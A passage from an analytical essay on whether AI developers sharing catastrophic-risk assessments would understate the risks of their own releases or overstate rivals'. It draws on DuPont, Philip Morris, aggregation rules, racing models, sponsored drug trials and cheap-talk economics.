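Policy experts gave less weight than these critics do to the concern that AI companies would use regulation to keep out rivals, at least in early 2024. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking what AI companies want from policy and how they try to get it. They interviewed people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and most thought that companies had not yet captured US policy.

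Only three interviewees discussed whether companies use AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that companies were trying to protect their market position. One said that AI companies had yet to sell their products successfully, so they had little to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers do not matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to reach the same level while it avoids new spending, which is very close to raising rivals' costs.

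The first of the two doubts is now much weaker, because The American Conservative reports that OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026. The second still applies to competition between the leaders, but not from small developers. The sample of 17 is also small, and the experts were describing lobbying, not estimates of risk.

Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted regulation to hold back its rivals would support it in private too, because it needs the rule to pass. The pattern is easier to explain if the public support is advertising or an attempt to divert attention.

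### DuPont and Philip Morris

In two older cases, companies fought the regulation of a harmful product and later supported it. DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont argued for more than a decade that the science was too weak to justify further controls, but in September 1986 it came out in support of a worldwide limit.

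Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, partly because falling demand for aerosols had left the industry with too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the skills to make them. But customers would not switch while CFCs remained cheap, so the new market depended on government limits. Those limits mainly hurt small producers, especially in developing countries, and so helped protect larger producers like DuPont from competition.

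DuPont did not need to exaggerate the danger to get them. In its September 1986 statement, the company said that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but that emissions three to five times as high would significantly deplete the ozone layer. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's scientists had reached a similar conclusion in an internal assessment that year and recommended limiting production to existing levels. DuPont's public position therefore roughly matched its private one. It was also less alarming than that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

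In early 1988, DuPont still called severe cuts in CFCs "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible" (Smith 1998). In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within about a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont's CFC sales were $600 million a year. By Smith's account that was only about 2% of total sales, so DuPont could afford to give them up.

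DuPont's choice of emphasis did follow its interests. After committing to a phase-out, it stopped stressing the scientific uncertainty and began to stress the risks of delay. In 1991 its executives urged the government to speed up the timetable. Smith is more suspicious of what it said about substitutes. While DuPont opposed controls, it said that there were no effective substitutes for important uses. Once it wanted a treaty, it said that it could develop them. When it wanted to go on selling CFCs, it said that substitutes were not yet ready for every use. These claims depended on DuPont's own research, so outsiders could not easily check them. Still, none of these accounts identifies a statement in which DuPont claimed a higher risk to the ozone layer than it believed. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who may have given a flattering account of the company's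 motives.

Philip Morris fought regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the way to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, shortly before it won, it began to seek FDA regulation. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports that Philip Morris strongly supported the tobacco law Congress passed in June 2009, while its competitors complained that the law would strengthen Philip Morris's position as market leader.

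Barker, in *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), examined an earlier version of the bill and found compromises that favoured Philip Morris. The bill banned most added flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, and it did not let the FDA ban cigarettes or raise the minimum purchase age above 18. One public health expert said Congress could rename it the "Marlboro Protection Act". Barker also reports that Philip Morris helped write legislation. It publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support for them, he writes, so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

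Philip Morris had a long record of understating the risk of smoking. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, tobacco companies routinely denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. In 1997 Philip Morris conceded only that nicotine had "mild pharmacological effects" and that smoking was addictive under some definitions. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) concluded from the company's internal documents that it supported regulation partly to repair its image. They warned that regulation might give the impression that its cigarettes were becoming safer. The company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).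 Philip Morris could therefore gain from a rule that made its product seem less dangerous.

DuPont and Philip Morris each backed a rule, but neither seems to have overstated a risk to get it. Scientists, health groups and environmentalists had already raised the alarm, so the companies could concentrate on the details of the rules. The two cases are good evidence that regulation can benefit the company it regulates, but they do little to show that a company would give a pool an inflated estimate, especially since neither company was one of a few voters whose numbers decided the outcome.

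Yandle's 1999 essay describes a case closer to a shaded report. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl put more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest off limits to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own, employed biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own. Timber prices rose, and the company earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. The biologists may have reported everything they found accurately, but the company biased the search by choosing where to send them. A developer could similarly pay for exhaustive tests of a rival's model and run only the usual tests on its own.

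### Which motives survive the replies

The simplest reply is that a company that warns of a danger cannot control the rules that follow. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, which do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs. Congress then adopted limits on HCFCs, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. It also imposed a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the extra revenue that scarcity would have brought DuPont. If an AI developer convinces a pool that some class of models is dangerous, the pool may likewise hold back that developer's next release.

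This reply is strongest against the claim that developers would overstate risk for publicity, at least inside a pool, because a delayed launch would probably cost more than the publicity is worth. A company that wants regulation to keep competitors out already expects to pay something and is betting that its rivals will pay more. DuPont's experience shows that this bet can partly fail, though Maxwell and Briscoe still count the large producers as winners. The reply barely weakens the motive to stall a rival if the pool judges one release at a time, because a high risk estimate for a rival's model does not commit the reporting developer to anything. That motive is weaker when the pool considers a pause for everyone, which would also stop the developer that is trying to catch up.

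Defenders of the companies also point out that people feared AI before the companies sold it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that concern about human extinction from AI goes back decades, to well before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, according to openparliament.ca. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative, so his concern came before the company had anything to sell. This history makes it hard to believe that companies invented the danger as a marketing device.

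But a founder who sincerely worries about catastrophic risk can still exaggerate it. One who has always believed that the risk is 5% can report 15% when the pooled assessment is of a competitor. Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, so advertising remains a reason to inflate an existing concern, though it did not cause the concern. The other two motives still apply in full, because they arise only once a company has rivals. Sincere worry could even strengthen the wish to halt a rival. A founder who believes that only their own company is careful enough would see a public benefit in holding everyone else back, much as Tan's "saviour premium" gives a developer a reason to go first.

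The usual answer to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone does not stop its rivals. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei argues for regulation because it also covers companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In Tan's model, even a developer that expects a catastrophe may refuse to stop alone, so a refusal is weak evidence that it has overstated the risk. Sacks's test is stronger if the two leaders are as far ahead as he says, because each would then have room for at least a short pause. Anthropic has delayed a training run, which is hard to explain as advertising alone.

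This reply does not rule out the other two motives, because a follower trying to freeze the leader or an established company trying to burden newcomers would also want a rule that binds everybody, just as a sincere developer would. The details of the rule should help to distinguish these motives. A rule meant to burden small developers needs a threshold low enough to catch them, and works better if it exempts models already on the market. Amodei's proposal targets "all US frontier AI companies", which would include Anthropic and leave out most small developers, although it could still make the frontier more expensive to reach. Timing is more useful for detecting an attempt to freeze the leader, because a follower with that motive should sound less alarmed once it has taken the lead. A tally of executives' statements over several years could show whether that happens.

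## The case that the direction depends on whose project is being judged

A developer has a reason to understate the risk of its own release and to overstate the risk of a rival's, so both earlier arguments can be right about the same company at the same time. On this view, the direction of a misreport depends on whether the developer would gain or lose if the pool held back the release in question.

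### The private cutoff

Suppose a developer gets G if a step goes ahead safely, loses L if the step ends in catastrophe, and gets H if the pool holds the step back. These amounts reflect sales, the developer's position against rivals, any concern for the public, and anything else it cares about.

A developer that puts the probability of catastrophe at p expects (1 − p)G − pL if the step goes ahead. It prefers a hold when H is larger than that, which happens when p is above

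p* = (G − H)/(G + L)

This is the developer's private cutoff. It is high when the developer would lose a lot by waiting, and low when the developer would suffer badly in a catastrophe. If H is greater than G, the cutoff is negative and the developer wants a hold even at zero risk.

Let T be the pool's threshold, and suppose for now that this one developer's report settles the decision.

- If p* is above T, the developer understates any risk between T and p*, because an honest report would cause a hold that it does not want.
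- If p* is below T, the developer overstates any risk between p* and T, because an honest report would let through a step that it wants stopped.
- At any other risk, an honest report already produces the decision the developer wants, so it has no reason to shade.

If the developer gets its way, it gains the distance between p and p*, multiplied by G + L. To deter misreporting, a penalty would have to be larger than that gain, after allowing for the chance that the developer isn't caught.

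The formula assumes that a hold removes the danger. If an outsider would take the same step anyway, H is lower and the private cutoff is higher. This is how Tan's cancellation effect appears in the calculation.

### Three developers judge one release

In the following invented example, the pool is judging the leader's next release and the pool threshold is 2%. Payoffs are in billions of dollars.

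| Developer | G | H | L | Private cutoff | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 6 | 40 | 8% | Understate risks between 2% and 8% |
| Close follower | 4 | 6 | Any amount | Below zero | Overstate risks below 2% |
| Distant follower | 2 | 1.9 | 3 | 2% | Report honestly |

The leader would earn 4 more by releasing than by waiting and would lose 50 in total if the release went wrong, so its cutoff is 4/50, or 8%. The close follower does better when the leader has to wait, so no evidence of safety would make it want the release. The release matters little to the distant follower, whose cutoff happens to match the pool's threshold.

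If the leader and the close follower share the same belief, only one of them has a reason to misreport under this rule. If both believe the risk is 1%, the leader reports honestly and the close follower overstates it. If both believe it is 5%, the close follower reports honestly and the leader understates it. The opposite biases can't cancel out because they don't occur together.

A small change in the distant follower's payoff from a hold would give it a reason to misreport. If the payoff were 1.8 instead of 1.9, its cutoff would be 4% and it would have a reason to understate the risk. If the payoff were 2, its cutoff would be zero and it would have a reason to overstate it. But it would gain little from misreporting. With a cutoff of 4% and a belief of 3%, the distant follower would gain only $50 million from a low report, while the leader would gain $2.5 billion at the same belief. A modest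 penalty could keep the distant follower honest, but it would do little to deter the leader.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to change what a hold is worth to each developer. If the pool paid the leader $3 billion for accepting a hold, H would rise to 9 and the leader's cutoff would fall to 2%. If the close follower would lose 10 in a catastrophe, charging it about $2.3 billion for a hold on the leader would raise its cutoff to 2% as well, and that charge would cover about three-quarters of the leader's payment. However, the pool would need to know each developer's payoffs, and the developers would have reasons to misreport those too. Competitors who paid the leader to keep a product off the market would also struggle to defend themselves in an antitrust case.

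In practice, no single report settles the decision, and each developer has to consider what the others will send. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen analysed a two-person committee whose members each have private evidence about a proposal but need different amounts of evidence to accept it. In the "disagreement zone", the same evidence would lead one member to accept the proposal and the other to reject it. They proved that members with different standards will not report truthfully if the decision responds to every small change in their reports. Each member also adjusts their own standard to counter the distortion they expect from the other.

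So even a developer whose cutoff equals the pool threshold may misreport. Suppose all three developers believe the risk is 1%, the pool averages their reports, and the close follower reports 4.5%. If the other two report honestly, the average is about 2.2% and the pool holds the release. If the distant follower reports 0% instead of 1%, the average falls to about 1.8% and the release goes ahead, which is what the distant follower wants at a risk of 1%.

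Li and colleagues also found that members with conflicting interests can share their evidence only in coarse form, such as yes-or-no votes or scores on a short scale. The more their interests conflict, the coarser the scale has to be. A pool might therefore do better to ask each developer whether the risk is above or below 2% than to ask for an exact figure. Developers can still vote dishonestly, but they can't give their votes extra weight by exaggerating. The model assumes that strong enough evidence would persuade every member, but no evidence would persuade a close follower that wants a hold at any level of risk.

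### Why opposite biases need not cancel

When some reports push the combined figure up and others push it down, the outcome depends on the pool's combining rule. In the table below, all three developers know the true risk, and the pool holds back the release only if the combined figure is above 2%. The geometric mean of three reports is the cube root of their product. It may appeal to a pool because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%.

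| True risk | Leader's report | Close follower's report | Distant follower's report | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Decision if all were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 2%, release | 3%, hold | 0%, release | Hold |
| 1% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 3.7%, hold | 1%, release | 0%, release | Release |
| 3% | 0.01% | 100% | 3% | 34%, hold | 3%, hold | 1.4%, release | Hold |
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1.3%, release | 1%, release | 0%, release | Hold |

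In the first case, the leader's report of zero lowers the mean to exactly 2%, so a release that should wait goes ahead. In the second, the leader understates the risk and the close follower overstates it, but the follower raises the mean by 3 percentage points while the leader lowers it by only a third of a point. As a result, the pool delays a release that is safe enough by the pool's own standard.

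The arithmetic mean favours whoever wants a hold, because dangerous steps have low probabilities. A developer that believes the risk is 3% can lower its report by only 3 percentage points but can raise it by 97. The geometric mean favours whoever wants a release, because it responds to ratios. In the third case, the leader divides its honest figure by 300, while the close follower can multiply its own by only 33 before reaching 100%. The leader's 0.01% therefore outweighs even a report of 100%. A report of exactly zero makes the result zero whatever the others report, so any member can force a release.

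A pool could reduce this problem by limiting the reports it accepts. Suppose it used the geometric mean but accepted only figures between 0.2% and 20%, a tenth of the threshold and ten times the threshold. A leader reporting the minimum and a close follower reporting the maximum would then cancel out, and the distant follower's report would decide the outcome. If the distant follower honestly reported 3%, the pooled figure would be 2.3% and the pool would hold the release. If its honest report were 1%, the pooled figure would be 1.6% and the release would go ahead.

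The median gives the right decision in the first three cases without any limits. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall, though imperfectly. They also find that averaging gives panel members a reason to misreport and that the median does not. For example, if a member's estimate is above the median, raising it changes nothing, and lowering it can only move the result further from what the member believes.

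But that argument applies to people who want the pooled figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate. Under the rules that Laraki and Varloot (2021) study in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, each expert does best by reporting the pooled output it prefers. A leader with a release at stake may believe that the risk is 3% but prefer a pooled figure of 1%, so the median gives it no reason to reveal the 3%. If the other two developers honestly report 1% and 3%, the leader can make the median 3% by honestly reporting 3%, or 1% by falsely reporting 0%.

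The fourth case in the table shows the median's other limit. The distant follower now sells products built on the leader's model, so it also wants the release and reports 1%. Two of the three reports are then too low, so the median is too. A pool that relies on the median therefore needs most of its members to be honest, or at least needs some to be biased upward and others downward. In an industry where companies invest in and buy from one another, even a pool with many members may not meet that condition.

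Organisations sometimes keep forecasters honest by paying them for accuracy. Laraki and Varloot exclude this method for events that are far in the future or potentially catastrophic, so developers pooling assessments of catastrophic risk could not rely on it either. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies. A committee's advice can therefore carry great weight even when some members have something to gain.

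### When a pause would bind everyone

A pause for every developer keeps their relative positions fixed instead of setting one developer back, so it can reverse a developer's incentive. The leader's incentive depends mainly on whether its lead is growing or shrinking.

A leader whose rivals are catching up expects 7 if everyone continues, because its advantage will soon disappear, and 8 if everyone pauses, because it keeps the advantage for longer. It wants a pause at any level of risk, so it would overstate a risk below 2%. A leader that is pulling away expects 10 if everyone continues and 8 if everyone pauses. With a loss of 40 in a catastrophe, its cutoff is 2/50, or 4%, so it would understate risks between 2% and 4%.

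The close follower has the opposite incentives. Suppose it expects a payoff of 6 if everyone continues and 4 if everyone pauses, and would lose 10 in a catastrophe. Its cutoff is 2/16, or 12.5%, so it has a reason to understate the risk. If the pause stopped only the leader, the follower might expect a payoff of 8 from it. It would then want the pause at any level of risk and would overstate a low one. The two cases differ only in which companies have to pause, since the follower's beliefs and place in the race are the same in both.

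Some developers may secretly keep working during a pause that formally binds them all. A leader that expects its rivals to do this would value the pause less and have a stronger reason to understate the risk. A long pause could have a similar effect on every member of the pool if companies outside the pool kept working.

Outsiders would find it hard to predict which way a leader is biased in such a decision, because whether its lead is growing depends partly on unreleased models that only their developers have seen. Two companies that both look like leaders might want opposite decisions because they expect different results from the next year of research.

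### How a developer makes its money

A company that sells access to its own model starts earning when the release goes ahead, and a long hold may leave the model out of date. G is therefore high and H is low, so the company has a high cutoff for its own releases. Its incentive is reversed for a rival's release.

A company that releases open weights, the files that let anyone run a model, may earn little from the model itself but gain when other firms build on it or when a free model forces rivals to lower their prices. A short hold might then cost it less than it would cost a company that sells access. But a pool could treat open weights as a special danger, because nobody can recall them after release. If the company expected a hold to become permanent, H would be low and its cutoff high.

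Open weights may also reduce L. If thousands of people have modified and copied a model, a court may find it harder to trace the harm to the original developer. Reducing the leader's loss in the first example from 40 to 15 would raise its cutoff from 8% to 16%. But fear of a public backlash could raise L, since a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that has caused harm.

A company that sells chips or cloud computing earns money when anybody trains or runs a large model, so it has a reason to understate the risk of nearly every release, including its competitors'. A pause on training would probably hurt a chip seller most, because its customers would need fewer new chips. It might object much less if the pool held back one release and the developer used the same computers for something else.

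Some companies have more than one of these interests. Suppose the close follower in the first example also rents computers to the leader, and would earn an extra 3 if the leader's release went ahead. Its G rises from 4 to 7 while H stays at 6. If it would lose 10 in a catastrophe, its cutoff becomes 1/17, or about 5.9%. The rental contract gives the company a reason to understate the risk instead of overstating it, so a prediction based only on its position in the race would be wrong.

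### When a leader would rather stop

The examples so far assume a value for H. In a real race, H depends on what the rivals do during the hold and afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this part of the problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September, shortly after Amodei's call to pace the frontier. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

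In their model, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed. A safety limit, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the limit. Once that firm passes the limit, both face a risk of disaster that tends to grow the further above it that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

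Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β. Pacing means advancing exactly with the safety limit, and racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm paces while its rival races, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth, because the rival's progress reduces its profits either way.

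Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a single disaster rate that summarises how costly an endless race from the safety limit would be. They look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, and find three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level on the safety limit cannot sustain permanent pacing.
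- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A constant disaster rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time a joint race takes to multiply each firm's profits by about 2.7. These firms would keep racing at any lower rate. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because a firm gives up less growth by staying within the limit.

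The middle region matters most for a pool because a developer's private cutoff could change there without any new evidence about risk. The danger, the profits and the technology are the same in both equilibria, and only the firms' expectations about each other differ. A leader that expected its rival to pace too might welcome a hold and report honestly, but if it expected the rival to race, it might understate the same risk to avoid the hold.

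In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races while it is behind. The leader may race for a while, then pause or slow down until the follower catches up, after which both firms pace if safety is close enough. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader starts exactly on the safety limit with a small lead, which it gives up because it expects permanent restraint in return. If the follower would race forever, the leader races at once, because that earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily. When safety is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium.

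A leader may prefer to stop if stopping would lead its closest rival to stop later, which complicates the prediction that leaders understate the risk of their own projects. But the follower wants to run its project while the leader waits, and it can gain from a hold on the leader alone even if it intends to cooperate afterwards. Its eagerness for such a hold is therefore poor evidence that it would refuse to stop itself.

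Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's work only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival responds. With g at 0.5 and a lag of 0.4, the lead is 0.2. If racing and pacing are both possible and the disaster rate always stays below the upper boundary, the firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is short enough. At a higher effective hazard, they can sustain it with any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress before deployment.

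Armstrong and colleagues' warning that knowledge of capabilities can increase danger seems to suggest the opposite. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager help explain the difference by changing Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the more capable team does not always win. When luck largely decides the race, nobody cuts corners, whether capabilities are public or not. As capability matters more, private capabilities at first create the most danger. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the more capable team is very likely to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness also helps because a firm can respond to its rival's progress during the race. A pool that shared information about capabilities would therefore probably help in a long, uncertain race but could do harm in a short, decisive one.

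In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms never send risk reports. Both firms know how the danger depends on capability and choose only how fast to develop. The model can therefore help explain when a developer would want a hold, but not whether it would lie to get or avoid one. The only harm from a disaster that it counts is the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about the wider harm.

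*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence that race position changes people's choices. The researchers paired participants in an imaginary AI race and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

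The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Participants took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind than when they were ahead, and more often after their opponent had chosen it.

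The result about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being further ahead made a player less likely to make an unsafe choice. But that effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and was not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, a lead was estimated to make an unsafe choice slightly more likely. The participants also played for themselves and did not run a company or report risk estimates. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that position in the race affects a developer's interests, but it does not show how those interests affect the developer's honesty about risk.

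### Drug trials with opposite sponsors

Head-to-head drug trials are the closest real parallel to developers judging one another's products. Unlike the industry-funded trials discussed earlier, in which a company tests only its own product, these compare a company's drug with a competitor's. The competitor may pay for another trial of the same two drugs. If the sponsor's interest affects the result, the winning drug should change depending on which company sponsors the trial.

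In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues looked for this pattern in trials of newer schizophrenia drugs. They found 42 reports of head-to-head trials. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and 30 of the sponsored reports had usable abstracts. The researchers replaced the drug names in these abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and asked two doctors who did not know the sponsors to judge which drug each abstract favoured.

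Of the 30 abstracts, 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. The two doctors agreed every time on which drug an abstract favoured. Of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug, so peer review did not remove the pattern. Trials of the same pair of drugs reached contradictory conclusions when different companies paid for them.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible causes. Some companies had tested risperidone, a competitor's drug, at up to 12 milligrams a day, although evidence from the mid-1990s put the best range at 4 to 8. Higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Some reports described the sponsor's good results in detail and mentioned the bad ones in a short sentence at the end.

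They stressed that this explanation was speculative. Most of the possible biases were subtle, and they did not interpret these as deliberate attempts to mislead. They suggested that a company testing a competitor's drug could ask the competitor to propose the dose. A similar practice would suit a pool well. Each developer could specify how others should set up its model for a test, so that a rival could not make the model look dangerous by removing its normal safeguards. The rival could still choose difficult questions.

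A later study gives stronger evidence that sponsorship itself affects the published result. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

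Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other, so companies' habit of testing their better drugs against weaker rivals cannot explain much of this gap. The gap was larger among industry trials, where competing companies had opposite interests, than between industry trials and independent ones. This fits the prediction that the direction of bias depends on whose product is being tested.

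Oostrom's explanation of the gap differs from the one Heres and colleagues suspected. Most of the gap came from publication bias, because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not account for it, as far as the data could show. The gap was smaller after leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits were changing at the same time. For a pool of risk assessments, this suggests that listing every planned test before anyone knows the results could do more good than closely checking the tests that developers choose to share.

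Like the Cochrane review, this evidence is mainly about how well drugs work, not about rare harms. It also shows only which drug did better, so when a sponsor's product wins, the sponsor may have made its own drug look better than it is, made the competitor's look worse, or both. The trials therefore cannot show that a developer would overstate a rival's risk by as much as it would understate its own.

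## Whether rivals would believe the reports, and how that changes the incentive to shade them

A doctor who knows that head-to-head drug trials tend to favour the sponsor's product can allow for that when reading one. Developers in a pool could do the same with each other's reports, because they know roughly who gains from a hold. On this fourth view, misreporting would not reliably push the pooled assessment up or down, because members would expect it and correct for it. But they might trust the reports so little that the pooled figure contained almost no information.

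People outside the industry already discount what developers say about risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies spent years warning about their technology while it made them enormous amounts of money. It quotes a New York legislator who says that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Because a legislator has no release at stake, this is evidence of general suspicion, but not of how a competitor would treat a confidential report.

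### How much a biased report can reveal

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can reveal. In their model, a sender knows some quantity and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses a figure. In the standard version, the receiver wants the figure to match the truth, and the sender wants it to differ from the truth by a fixed amount, called the bias. Both know the bias, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen figure and the one it wants.

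In the textbook example, the quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the answer to be 0.1 too high. For a pool, the quantity could be the risk from a release, somewhere between 0% and 10%, with a rival wanting the pooled figure to be one percentage point too high. If the pool believed every number, a rival that thought the risk was 3% would report 4%. Once the pool learned to subtract a point, the rival would report 5%. Each correction would lead to a larger exaggeration, so no exact number could keep its meaning. An honest rival would do no better, because the pool would read its 3% as 2%.

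A rival can report credibly with two vaguer messages, "low" for any risk below 3% and "high" for any risk above it. The pool then uses the middle of the reported range, which is 1.5% for "low" and 6.5% for "high". A rival that believes the risk is exactly 3% wants the pool to use 4%, which is equally far from both figures, so it has no preference between the messages. A rival with a lower estimate prefers to say "low" and one with a higher estimate prefers to say "high", so neither has a reason to lie.

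Each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, a difference of four points here. Two ranges, three and seven points wide, fit between 0% and 10%, but there is no room for a third. If the bias is 2.5 points or more, only one range fits, and the reports give the pool no information. The table shows the most informative outcome for several biases, with the typical error calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

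| How much too high the sender wants the figure | Ranges it can credibly report | Pool's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0–1%, 1–3%, 3–6%, 6–10% | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 points | 0–1.3%, 1.3–4.7%, 4.7–10% | 1.3 points |
| 1 point | 0–3%, 3–10% | 1.8 points |
| 2.5 points or more | None | 2.9 points |

In every row, the pool's figure is correct on average. With a bias of one point, the rival says "low" 30% of the time and "high" 70% of the time, and the resulting figures average 5%, the same as the true risks. The rival doesn't shift the average, but it makes the figures less accurate, which harms the rival too. Its expected loss is about 4.1 squared points, compared with 1 if it could bind itself to tell the truth. A developer that expects others to distrust it therefore has a selfish reason to accept an outside check.

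For a leader that wants the figure to be one point too low, the split between "low" and "high" moves from 3% to 7%. The other developers in the pool then take "low" to mean 3.5% and "high" to mean 8.5%. They therefore learn a lot from a leader's warning about its own model but little from its reassurance.

Motivated belief is easier to correct than deliberate shading. If a developer's staff sincerely underestimate every risk by one point, whoever combines the reports can add a point and recover the exact figure, because sincere people won't adjust their reports to offset the correction. But those combining the reports have to know the size and direction of the bias. In the earlier example of a pause for everyone, a leader may want a high or a low figure depending on whether its lead is growing. If they guess the direction wrong, the correction makes the error worse.

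The receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model can also interpret a message freely, whereas a pool that averages reports by a fixed formula can't discount any of them. Its members could compensate only by shading their own reports, as in the committees that Li, Rosen and Suen studied. The fourth view fits a pool better if members discuss the reports before deciding.

The claim that errors will not lean one way is also weaker when the pool can only hold or release. Suppose a pool with a threshold of 2% again considers all risks between 0% and 10% equally likely, and relies on the leader from the earlier three-developer example, who will vouch for any release with a risk below 8%. The leader's assurance then implies an average risk of 4%, which is above the threshold, so the pool holds the release even when the leader honestly believes that the risk is 1%. If the pool had instead expected a risk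 between 0% and 3%, the average would be 1.5%, and it would let every release through, including those with a risk above 2%. When reports carry no information, the pool falls back on its earlier opinion, which may be too high or too low.

### Whether opposed developers would correct each other

A pool can include developers with opposite interests, which might make up for the weakness of each report. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who both know the truth. The experts speak in turn and in public, and everyone knows their biases. The decision maker knows only the range of possibilities and can interpret the advice freely.

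Krishna and Morgan proved that the two experts never reveal everything they know in this set-up, even though they have identical information. If both are biased in the same direction, the decision maker learns no more from the pair than from the less biased expert alone. Adding the more biased expert can also make the decision maker's estimate less accurate. In one of their examples, converted to the 0–10% scale, one expert wants the figure to be 0.25 points too high and the other wants it 1.1 points too high. The first expert alone could credibly report the four ranges in the top row of the table. With both experts, one possible outcome has boundaries at 0.06%, 1.2% and 3.4%, and the typical error rises from 0.9 points to about 1.6. A pool that consulted a leader and a chip seller that both wanted a release might therefore gain nothing from the chip seller.

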